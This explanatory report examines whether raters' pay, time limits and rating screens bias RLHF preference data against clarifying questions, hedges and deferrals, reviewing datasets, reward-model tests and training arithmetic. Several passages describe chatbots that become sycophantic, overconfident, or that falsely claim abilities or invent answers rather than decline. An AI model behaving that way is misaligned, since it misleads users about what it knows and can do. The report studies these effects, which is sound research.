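# Do rater pay and task design bias preference data toward immediate answers?

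## How is preference data made, and what counts as an immediate answer?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model that can only continue a piece of text. Its maker turns it into an assistant with further training, part of which uses choices made by people who read two replies to the same request and mark the better one. These recorded choices are called preference data. The people who make them are called raters (many papers say annotators or labelers), and they may work for pay or volunteer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that trains a chatbot on such choices, became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

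Most raters make these choices as a job. The people who hire them pay by the item or by the hour, decide what the screen shows, write the instructions and check the results. Those conditions might push raters toward replies that answer at once, and away from replies that ask the user a question, admit doubt or decline to answer. If so, chatbots learn to answer too readily, for reasons that have little to do with what users want.

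### Four replies to one request

Suppose a user types "When do the clocks go back?" and names no country. A chatbot could reply in at least four ways.

- An immediate answer commits to one reading of the request and answers it in full, without a question or a stated doubt: "On the last Sunday in October."
- A clarifying question asks the user for missing information before answering: "Which country are you in?"
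- A hedge is wording that marks an answer as uncertain: "I'm not sure, but I think it's the last Sunday in October."
- A deferral declines to answer for lack of knowledge or access, or sends the user to a better source: "I don't have this year's dates. Your government's website will list them."

The immediate answer is correct in London. It is a week early in Chicago, where the clocks change on the first Sunday in November, and about half a year off in Sydney.

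Real replies do not always fit one of these types. "The last Sunday in October in Britain, a week later in the United States" covers two readings without asking a question, and it is probably a better reply to this request than any of the four. A reply can also answer and then ask a question. Any count of questions or hedges in a dataset depends a good deal on how the person counting classifies such replies.

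### From a choice to a trained chatbot

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train the chatbot on example questions with good answers, so that it replies instead of rambling. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which scores replies. Last, they train the chatbot to write replies that score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established this procedure, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

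Say a rater sees the immediate answer about the clocks (A) next to the clarifying question (B) and picks A. The record holds the prompt, a "chosen" reply and a "rejected" one. "Chosen" means only that the rater thought that reply was better than the other. As Lambert points out, both may be wrong. Many projects also ask raters how much better the chosen reply is. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used an eight-step scale in its early work, then reduced each rating to a win or loss before training the reward model.

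The reward model is itself a language model, with an added layer that puts out a single number. The usual way to link its scores to raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. With r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1 and A has a 73 per cent chance of winning. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising −log P(chosen beats rejected), which in this example is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. If raters pick A in 73 out of 100 such pairs, over many pairs, the difference in scores settles near 1.

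Then the chatbot writes fresh replies to other prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score if the chatbot drifts too far from the starting model, and a setting called β fixes the penalty's weight. If the chatbot had only two possible replies, the best trade-off between score and drift would multiply the odds of the better-scoring one by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. If raters prefer the immediate answer by 55 to 45, the gap is about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds of an immediate answer rise about sevenfold, so a model that used to ask a question instead in 30 cases out of 100 would now ask it in about 5. Real training only approximates that optimum, but it can still turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong one in the chatbot's behaviour.

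Lambert notes that in the standard set-up, each episode is a single prompt and a single reply, and the reply has no influence on what prompt comes next. So the reward model scores a question like "Which country are you in?" before anyone has answered it. A rater who sees only the next reply, and so gives what researchers call a single-turn label, is in the same position. That rater sees the whole of an immediate answer but has to credit a question before seeing the reply it leads to.

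### Who compares the replies, and on what terms

Companies disclose little about how they make preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It describes how raters made the 40,476 comparisons in a dataset released by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Most prompts came from logs of real chatbot use, and two different models replied to each. Three to five raters independently judged each pair on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not choose a tie, but they could separately mark "Neither response is valid". They had to justify their choice in a sentence or two, and they could search the web but not consult a chatbot. In longer conversations they judged only the last reply.

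Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part through the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience as software engineers. These raters differ from the anonymous workers on early crowdwork sites. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a similar workforce behind today's chatbots: professionals who have lost their jobs, writers short of work, full-time workers taking a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

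In the NVIDIA data, the set-up of the job may have affected the labels. Scale AI's raters mostly called one reply "better", two steps from the centre of the scale, while Translated's ratings clustered around near-ties. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give firmer judgements. They also say that Translated's prompts, which were in other languages and came from an older collection, may have been easier. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

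The dataset leaves out many prompts for which a deferral would have been the right reply. Raters skipped any prompt that called for facts later than July 2024, internet access, or medical, legal or financial advice.

Critics mention pay more than any other working condition, but there is little public information about it. A piece rate is a fixed payment for each completed item, however long it takes. At a dollar an item, a rater who spends three minutes on each earns $20 an hour, and one who spends five minutes earns $12, so taking longer to think lowers the rater's hourly earnings. Hourly pay removes that incentive to rush. In the NVIDIA paper, the vendors promise fair or at least minimum-wage pay, but they don't say whether they pay by the item or by the hour.

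Much current work pays by the hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a count by a commercial job board, found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Advertised rates for US residents in law, medicine and finance ran from $24 to $300, depending on the platform. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a higher offer to attorneys for teaching and grading models. These advertisements don't show how many jobs pay by the item, and many are for tasks other than comparing two replies. Still, an explanation based on piece rates alone would fit expert work poorly.

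Hourly workers can also be under time pressure. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics, low wages and unpaid training among the workers' complaints. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese-language feature from 凤凰网, follows a writer who had to install monitoring software before the data company Mercor would let her start. Her first project ended without warning after a few days. On her second, grading real conversations with a chatbot, she worked until she had to sleep.

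The rating screen and quality checks could also matter. Lambert calls the design of rating screens more an art than a science, because hardly anyone has studied how small changes affect raters' choices. Some projects identify careless raters by mixing in gold questions, which have a known correct label. NVIDIA's team instead kept the three labels that agreed most and discarded the rest, which removes slips but would also remove the label of a lone rater who thought the clarifying question was the better reply. The buyer and vendor agree on the instructions before work begins, and these may spell out what raters should reward.

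### The claim under test

The suspicion is that payment by the item, a time limit, or a screen that stops at the next reply gives raters little reason to imagine how the conversation would continue. They would then prefer an immediate answer to a question, because the question seems to leave the work unfinished. Over thousands of items, these choices would bias the labels toward immediate answers. A reward model trained on those labels would score such answers higher, and a chatbot trained on those scores would ask, hedge and defer less often than its users want.

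This explanation is plausible, but haste does not obviously favour full answers. A question such as "Which country are you in?" takes two seconds to read, while a long answer may need checking, so a hurried rater could just as well approve the question, or click at random. Raters might also dislike questions for reasons unrelated to pay. Lambert mentions prefix bias, in which a reply's opening words influence the judgement disproportionately. This could count against a reply that opens with "I'm not sure" even if the rater earned $400 an hour.

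The raters may be right to prefer immediate answers, since many clarifying questions are unnecessary. If nine in ten people who ask about the clocks live in Britain, the immediate answer serves most of them and saves them a turn. Deferring can also mean giving fewer correct answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when it has to answer from memory. As a result, it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is about the same.

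A majority for immediate answers does not by itself show bias. In this report, *tilt* means a systematic preference for immediate answers in the labels, beyond what users would choose once they saw how the exchange ended. If 70 per cent of raters pick the immediate answer, and 55 per cent of users would pick it after seeing both conversations through, the tilt is 15 percentage points. Ordinary preference data include only the first figure. The second must be measured separately to tell whether raters favour immediate answers more than users would.

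Random error in the labels is a much smaller worry than a bias toward immediate answers. Suppose that users who knew the outcome would choose the clarifying question over the immediate answer in 60 cases out of 100. If one label in five is reversed by accident, the labels will favor the question in 56 cases. That is a weaker majority, but it is still a majority, and more data will make it clearer. Now suppose there are no accidents, but raters choose the immediate answer in a quarter of the cases where the question is better. The labels will then favor the question in only 45 cases. The reward model will score it below the immediate answer, and more data collected in the same way will only reinforce the mistake.

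High agreement between raters does not rule out a tilt toward immediate answers, since raters who share a habit will agree with one another. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which they attribute partly to removing outlying labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI-made preference data are the reverse. A tilt toward immediate answers would be an exception to the low bias he expects of human data, but not the only one, since he lists a preference for long replies and for flattery among the biases that raters pass on.

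### How much training still uses human comparisons

Developers still collect human comparisons, but they now also use two other sources of feedback. One is a language model that compares or scores replies in place of a human rater. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. The other source is tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely on such tasks and added reward models for general preferences in the final stage.

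According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading companies knows how much preference data comes from humans and how much from AI. Lambert adds that academic studies find AI preference labels about as good as human ones, but the companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, and argued that human feedback remains important where no program can check the reply, such as when a story is meant to be engaging. Anthropic's September 2026 system card still lists "preference selection" first among its crowd workers' tasks.

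This mixture of sources makes it harder to tell why a chatbot seldom asks clarifying questions. An AI judge may have its own bias, and a program that compares the final answer with a key gives no credit for a clarifying question, however sensible. The chatbot may have learned to avoid questions from either of these rather than from the raters.

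## Do human labels mark down questions, hedges and deferrals?

In most of the public preference datasets that researchers have examined, replies that hedge, ask a question or decline lose more often than they win, though often by a small margin. It is harder to say why, because these replies also tend to differ in other ways from the replies they are compared with. Researchers have studied hedges the most, clarifying questions much less, and deferrals very little.

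### Hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) made the first count in *Relying on the Unreliable*. To find out why chatbots sounded so sure of themselves, they examined the data used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The data came from four sets: OpenAI's comparisons of answers by WebGPT, a model that could search the web; OpenAI's comparisons of summaries; Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" collection, usually called HH-RLHF; and a synthetic set of paired replies to instructions.

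They detected hedges with text patterns. They read chatbots' answers to exam questions, wrote patterns for the phrases they saw, and checked a random hundred matches by hand. They repeated this for six rounds, until more than 90 per cent of the matches were right. The final list had 105 hedging expressions and 76 emphatic ones, such as "I'm 100% certain".

Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of the rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9 per cent less often than plain ones. Whether the 9 per cent is a relative difference or percentage points, raters chose the hedged text between 45 and 48 times in 100. The effect is small, but training can magnify it, as in the worked example above.

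Raters did not favour emphatic wording either. It appeared in 2.95 per cent of rejected texts and 2.72 per cent of chosen ones, and it lost to plain text by 9 per cent. So the labels favour plain statements, which is not quite the same as favouring confidence. The two may be close in practice, since people in a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues relied on plain answers about as often as on emphatic ones. Hedged texts lost to emphatic texts by 8 per cent, although both did equally badly against plain text. The pairs come from different prompts, so these results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to rely much on margins of this size.

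They also had the reward model score replies to "What is the capital of X?" that used 30 common phrasings, including openings such as "I think it's". Plain wording scored 4.03 on average, emphatic wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording means that the plain reply should win 99.7 per cent of the time. No preference in the counts is nearly that strong. The model may have exaggerated a weak pattern in its training data, or such short replies may have been unlike that data. It is a single model from 2023 or earlier, and later tests of other reward models are a better guide to what chatbots learn.

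The count may not show that raters dislike hedges. The headline figures pool four different datasets, one of which is synthetic and so is weak evidence of human taste. In the summaries, a "maybe" may just repeat a doubt in the original text. The patterns also came from answers to multiple-choice questions, so they could be less accurate on summaries or long conversations. Zhou and colleagues warn that other researchers may need to adapt them to new material.

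The more serious problem is that hedged answers may be worse answers. In the same paper, when chatbots answered exam questions and stated how sure they were, 53 per cent of the emphatic answers were correct, against 32 per cent of the hedged ones. At those rates, a rater with no dislike of hedging would still choose the hedged reply over the emphatic one in only about 40 cases out of 100, if they judged only correctness, always spotted the right answer, and chose at random when both replies were right or both were wrong. The preference datasets contain other models and tasks, so this figure doesn't carry over directly, but the gap it implies is larger than the one in the labels.

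A better test would have the same chatbot answer the same request both cautiously and boldly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did roughly that in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave five models how-to questions, news articles to summarise and product descriptions to write, and added an instruction hidden from the raters. One version told the models to respond in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another asked for an authoritative and persuasive response. Some crowdworkers scored the replies for quality, others marked errors, and the three researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves.

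| Style of reply | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the most errors in the cautious replies and the fewest in the assertive ones, which is the reverse of the actual order. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious replies had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

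The percentages in the researchers' column fit six errors in 48 cautious replies and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the true difference in accuracy between the styles is uncertain. It is much more certain that the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in assertive replies. This also fits another result from the project, in which raters were more likely to mark a reply as factually wrong if it had been written for a different request, although their instructions told them to judge factual accuracy separately. A bad overall impression seems to affect how raters judge particular faults.

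Quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68 across all replies, and cautious replies scored lowest. But the instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and offered an explanation of ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks this reply down is not showing a bias against hedges. The error rates in the table leave out refusals, so they are stronger evidence than the quality scores. They suggest that assertive wording makes raters miss some wrong answers, which is one way that preference data could become biased toward immediate answers.

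Newer counts show the same pattern in HH-RLHF, but not in every dataset. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one reply's list from the other's, and trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to describe the differences with 32 recurring features. A language model named each feature after reading examples, and a second one checked the names against 300 other pairs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant. Controlling for length is an improvement because raters tend to prefer long replies and an "I don't know" is usually short.

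In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a reply's win rate by 14 points, a loss of about 57 to 43. The two replies differed on this feature in 23 per cent of pairs. HH-RLHF is also one of the four datasets in the 2024 count, so the two results are partly based on the same labels. The feature also combines hedging with dodging the question, and most people would dislike dodging.

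Elsewhere the picture is mixed:

- On Reddit, where the "labels" are readers' votes on comments, a definitive and unqualified answer gained 8 points.
- In Community Alignment, a dataset about values and tastes, making the answer depend on the person's circumstances changed the win rate by only 1 point.
- In PRISM, where people discussed contentious subjects with chatbots, replies that asserted a definite opinion lost 8 points, and replies that would not express one lost 14.

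Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results provide little evidence about how raters judge hedges on factual questions.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, kept such questions in. They took 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public site where visitors compare two chatbots' replies, and had a language model mark which reply showed more of a given trait. Their measure, called strength, runs from −1 to 1 and multiplies how lopsided people's choices are by the share of pairs in which the replies differ on the trait. A trait that people strongly dislike can therefore score near zero if few pairs differ on it. More confident statements scored +0.10, and acknowledging limits or uncertainty scored −0.05. People do seem to prefer confidence here, unlike in the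 2024 count. Different definitions may explain this, since a language model can call a plain statement confident, while the text patterns counted only explicit emphasis. However, these figures do not control for length, and longer replies scored +0.16.

### Clarifying questions

The most direct evidence on how human labels treat clarifying questions comes from a single feature in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues found that giving direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question raised a reply's win rate by 7 points, which means the direct reply wins by roughly 53 to 47. The replies differed in this way in 24 per cent of pairs.

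That is half the penalty for uncertainty in the same dataset, and even this may overstate how much raters dislike good questions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different software for representing the text, the nearest matching feature was answering with substance "instead of expressing confusion or asking for clarification". HH-RLHF dates from 2022, when chatbots may have asked for clarification because they had lost track of the conversation. In reply to the question about the clocks, "Which country are you in?" would be sensible, while "What do you mean by clocks?" would show confusion. A count that combines the two can't show whether raters object to both.

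Other counts bear less directly on this question. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, searched UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, for questions of any kind, including rhetorical ones and "Would you like to know more?" They found questions in 13.77 per cent of preferred replies and 18.35 per cent of dispreferred ones. The gap is far too large to be chance, and proportionally it is more than twice the gap for hedges in the 2024 count. But UltraFeedback's preferences are synthetic, so hurried human raters did not cause the gap.

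In the Chatbot Arena sample, ending with a follow-up question had a strength of −0.03. This reflects human preference, but ending with a question is different from asking one before answering, because the user already has what they wanted and the question may only be there out of politeness.

We might learn more from prompts that are open to several readings, because a question is most useful there. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair of replies. After setting aside ties and cases where everyone had only a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. An underspecified prompt played a part in 20 per cent of the disagreements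 in MultiPref and 22 per cent in HelpSteer2, or about 8 and 5 per cent of all pairs.

Zhang and colleagues define this category as pairs in which each reply addresses a different valid reading of the prompt, so most of these pairs don't compare an answer with a question. For example, when told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database), one chatbot described itself as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt and waited. Raters split because each had a different reading in mind. No immediate answer could have pleased them all, which is an argument for asking, but the split doesn't show how they would have rated a question. The public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so a count of wins in it will miss some of the most relevant cases.

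The paper does compare questions with other replies, but with a language model as the judge. On underspecified prompts, replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, and replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48. A second test used the 50 most divisive prompts in a benchmark called WildBench. Six of these were underspecified and drew a question from at least one chatbot. The question lost in five of the six, but that is too few cases to support a conclusion. The gap in average scores is not strong evidence of bias either, because a reply that covers both readings, like the one about the clocks in Britain and the United States, is often better than a question.

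The only usable estimate from human raters is modest and comes from a dataset more than four years old. Nobody seems to have counted how often raters prefer a well-judged clarifying question from a recent chatbot to an immediate answer from a recent chatbot.

### Deferrals

The largest figures are for refusals, but most of them are not about deferrals. On LMArena, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request cut the win rate by 31 points, so refusals lost by about 65 to 35. When they read the pairs where this feature was strongest, they found chatbots correctly refusing toxic requests while the rival reply often complied. When visitors want something harmful and vote for the chatbot that supplies it, their votes don't show how people rate a deferral such as "I don't have this year's dates".

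The estimate looks sound, but it measures something else. The replies differed on refusal in 16 per cent of pairs, and 16 per cent of −0.31 is −0.05, the strength that Findeis and colleagues report for refusals in their own Chatbot Arena sample.

Hosking and colleagues' study is more relevant, because its requests were harmless. They asked which of ten kinds of error best predicted a low quality score, and refusal was the strongest predictor, well ahead of factual errors. The people who gave the scores had not seen the list of errors, so nobody had told them to penalise refusals. But the category covered only refusals of reasonable requests, such as declining to explain how to make sloe gin, and raters are right to mark those down as unhelpful. Still, the result suggests that if a refusal lowers the score more than a factual error does, and raters overlook most factual errors anyway, a chatbot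 that doesn't know the answer will score better by making one up than by declining.

The fairest test of a deferral is a request that the chatbot cannot fulfil. One feature on LMArena comes close. In 9 per cent of pairs, one chatbot falsely claimed it could generate images and the other said it couldn't. The false claim lost by only 3 points, even though the user could see at once that no image had appeared. Users may not discover a made-up date or citation until much later, and raters may never discover it.

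Raters also disagree about these cases. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, refusals about what the chatbot could do accounted for 4 per cent of disagreements in each dataset. One prompt was a garbled sum. One chatbot said it was impossible to evaluate, and the other offered a possible interpretation. There are too few examples to show whether raters usually prefer the refusal or the answer. Some datasets can't be used to study this question because their makers removed the relevant prompts in advance, as NVIDIA's team did with requests for recent facts.

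### Pay, time and the screen

None of these researchers varied the pay, the time limit or the rating screen while keeping the replies the same. Without such a comparison, even a perfect count of wins and losses would not show whether working conditions caused them.

In their data, Reddit readers favour unqualified answers even though they earn nothing for their votes, so payment by the item can't be the only source of such a preference. But Reddit comments differ from chatbot replies in too many ways for a comparison with paid raters to show how much payment adds.

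Hosking and colleagues did pay by the item in their error study, at 30 pence for scoring a pair of replies and 60 pence for checking a pair for errors. Median earnings were more than £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes for a typical error check. In that time a rater had to read the request and both replies, look for several kinds of error, and use Wikipedia or Google to check the facts. Raters working that quickly might well trust a confident tone. But all of them worked on these terms, so there is no slower or better-paid group to compare them with.

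MultiPref is the closest to a proper comparison, since two experts and two non-experts judged each pair. Findeis and colleagues found that both groups preferred longer replies, but the experts' preference was weaker (0.30 to 0.32, against 0.37 for non-experts). The groups differed most over length, formatting and formality, not over questions or hedges. MultiPref varied the raters' expertise by design, but not their pay or pace, so the effects of any differences in pay or pace can't be separated from those of expertise.

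## Does the tilt carry over into reward models and chatbots?

Reward models learn to give hedged answers lower scores, often much lower. There is less evidence that chatbots trained with these models hedge less or ask fewer questions, and nobody seems to have traced a preference against clarifying questions from raters' choices to a finished chatbot. The mathematics of training explains why even a slight preference could matter.

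### How training enlarges a small preference

In the opening example, a 55 to 45 preference for the immediate answer raised its odds about sevenfold. The gap in scores behind that figure is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With β as the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best compromise gives each reply a probability proportional to

P_start(reply) × e^(score/β)

Dividing this expression for the immediate answer by the same expression for the question gives the starting odds times e^(gap/β). The factor of 7 (7.4 before rounding) is for a β of 0.1. At 0.05 it would be about 55, because halving β squares the factor.

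The table shows how many questions remain after training a model that initially asks a question in 30 out of 100 replies.

| Raters who prefer the immediate answer | Gap in scores | Questions left, β = 0.1 | Questions left, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 76 | 96 |
| 53% | 0.12 | 11 | 4 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is close to the one usable human estimate for clarifying questions, the 53 to 47 split in HH-RLHF.

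Training amplifies honest preferences too. If 60 per cent of users really would choose the immediate answer after seeing both conversations through, a chatbot trained on perfect labels would almost never ask a question, so rarely asking is not in itself evidence of a tilt. A tilt that moves the labels from 60 to 65 per cent changes hardly anything, because the chatbot already asks almost no questions at 60. A tilt does the most damage when opinion is nearly even and it reverses the majority. Moving the labels from 45 to 55 per cent cuts the model's questions from 76 to 5.

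The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, that the gap is the same on every such prompt, that the chatbot has only two replies to choose from, and that training reaches the best compromise. Real training usually stops short of that compromise, which makes the effect smaller. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer who doubled every score would have to double β to get the same result. The factors of 7 and 55 are illustrations, not estimates for any real chatbot.

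*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general case, with any number of possible replies. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, but its mathematics applies to any trait. Training makes a trait more common if, among the replies the starting model would write, those with the trait tend to score higher. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means stronger training.)

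The size of the change therefore depends heavily on the starting model. It is largest when the model is about as likely to ask as to answer, and close to zero when the model nearly always does one or the other. If a model asks a question in only one reply out of a hundred, training cannot reduce that rate much further. Better labels alone would also be slow to teach it to ask, because training would have few questions to reward.

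Counting how often immediate answers win can also mislead. Suppose there are ten questions the model might ask about one prompt. Raters slightly prefer the immediate answer to nine of them, by 55 to 45, but prefer the tenth question to the answer by 95 to 5. The answer wins nine of the ten match-ups, but the tenth question scores so high that the questions' average score is 0.11 above the answer's. Training therefore makes questions more common, especially the good one. A dataset full of poor questions, as HH-RLHF may be, can't show whether raters would favor a good question this strongly.

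Shapira and colleagues then tested the theory on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers also had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies increased, the kept reply agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

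So a gap in reward-model scores predicts which way a chatbot's behaviour moves. But the experiment started from the reward models and did not trace their scores back to raters' choices. The reward models also favoured the correction on most prompts, so training on human preferences does not necessarily push behaviour in the bad direction in every case.

### Why more raters do not cancel a shared lean

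Collecting more labels reduces random error but not a tilt that raters share. With 1,000 labels on similar pairs, chance moves the overall result by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, and with 100,000 by about 0.16. A shared tilt of 3 points stays at 3 points in both cases.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to working conditions. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material, or other strain, could change what a rater rewards. If a fifth of the labels come from raters under such strain, and it shifts their choices by 15 points, the whole dataset shifts by 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, a gap of 0.12, as in the second row of the table.

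This can happen without raters influencing one another, as long as they lean the same way. Separately, similarity between raters who share an employer or a schedule means the data contain less information than their size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research that divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters who give one label each provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Chance could then move the result by about 7 points, so an auditor would struggle to notice a shift of 3.

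All these numbers are invented for illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but they did not measure any effect. Most of the evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderation, which is a different job from comparing chatbot replies. They also predict a preference for replies that comfort a distressed user at once and put off any advice, which is different from a preference for immediate answers.

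The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the shift, so it would hold for piece rates or time limits if those push raters in one direction. The audit plan includes a useful check of whether a rater's choices drift during a session while the kind of prompt stays the same. A company with time-stamped labels could run this check on choices between immediate answers and questions, but public datasets often lack the rater identities it requires.

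### What reward models do with a hedge

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on questions with known answers, drawn from four collections covering arithmetic, general knowledge, academic subjects and reasoning. Each answer came in two versions that differed only in their opening words, "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", which makes the comparison cleaner than any count of labels.

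Three of the models belong to the Skywork family, including the one that then led RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. The fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth, DeBERTa, is an older model from OpenAssistant, the project whose training data Zhou and colleagues searched for hedges.

The researchers first checked how often each model scored the correct answer above a wrong one. When they added the hedge to only the correct answer, that rate fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. DeBERTa had little accuracy to lose, because it was barely better than guessing on RewardBench 2. On the arithmetic questions, the top-ranked Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

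It is reasonable to prefer plain wording when the answer is right, since a needless "I'm not sure" doesn't help the user. This preference becomes a fault when both answers are wrong, because the hedged version at least warns the user. On arithmetic, the same Skywork model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in 0.7 per cent of cases. The one exception among the twenty combinations of model and question set was the Allen Institute's model, which preferred hedged wrong answers 63 per cent of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions.

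These preferences are far more lopsided than those in the labels, where hedged texts won 45% to 48% of the time. That may be because the test holds everything else equal, so even a slight dislike of hedging decides the result. A slight dislike should still produce only a small gap in a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores, but Fein and colleagues mostly report which text won, not the size of the gap. Hedging also outweighed differences in correctness, which suggests that the gap is often large. But the result can't be attributed to hurried raters, because Skywork's developers built their preference data using both people and AI, and some of the dislike may come from AI judgements.

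Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without collecting new labels. They recorded the reward model's internal activity, as lists of numbers, for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction representing hedging. They then subtracted the part of the activity along that direction before the model computed its score. The average penalty for a hedge fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at about 70 per cent. The corrected models still tended to prefer the plain version when they could tell the right answer from the wrong ones, and the hedged version when they could not.

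The correction also worked on ordinary prompts, to a lesser degree. It changed which reply a reward model preferred in 257 cases on RewardBench 2. A language model rated the replies for uncertainty on a scale from 1 to 10, and the newly preferred ones averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for those preferred before. A developer could therefore undo much of a bias against hedging after collecting the labels. Nobody has shown that this works for clarifying questions, which vary much more in wording and depend much more on the prompt. Fein and colleagues found that the same method failed for sycophancy because it removed useful agreement along with the harmful kind.

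### From scores to behaviour

Fein and colleagues did not train any chatbots, so their results don't show whether a biased reward model produces a chatbot that hedges less. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already studied both reward models and the chatbots trained with them. They attached either a high confidence rating (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same reply. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether the reply was good or bad.

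They also compared two chatbots with their earlier versions from before preference training. When asked to rate their confidence in answers to common-sense questions, the earlier versions used a wide range of the scale, but after preference training the ratings bunched near the top. The results for the reward models and the chatbots both fit the theory. However, the chatbots were trained on data with few explicit confidence ratings, so the reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps a preference for assured wording.

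A model can become more confident without becoming overconfident if it also becomes more accurate. Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training made stated confidence match accuracy less well, but their results are more mixed. With Llama, one of their two models, the mismatch shrank in nine of twelve tests, apparently because the model got more answers right. With Mistral, the other model, it mostly grew slightly. The remedies they propose had a clearer effect. In one, they gave the reward model extra training pairs in which a good reply wins with a high confidence rating and a bad reply wins with a low one. Chatbots trained against this reward model usually stated confidence that fitted their accuracy better.

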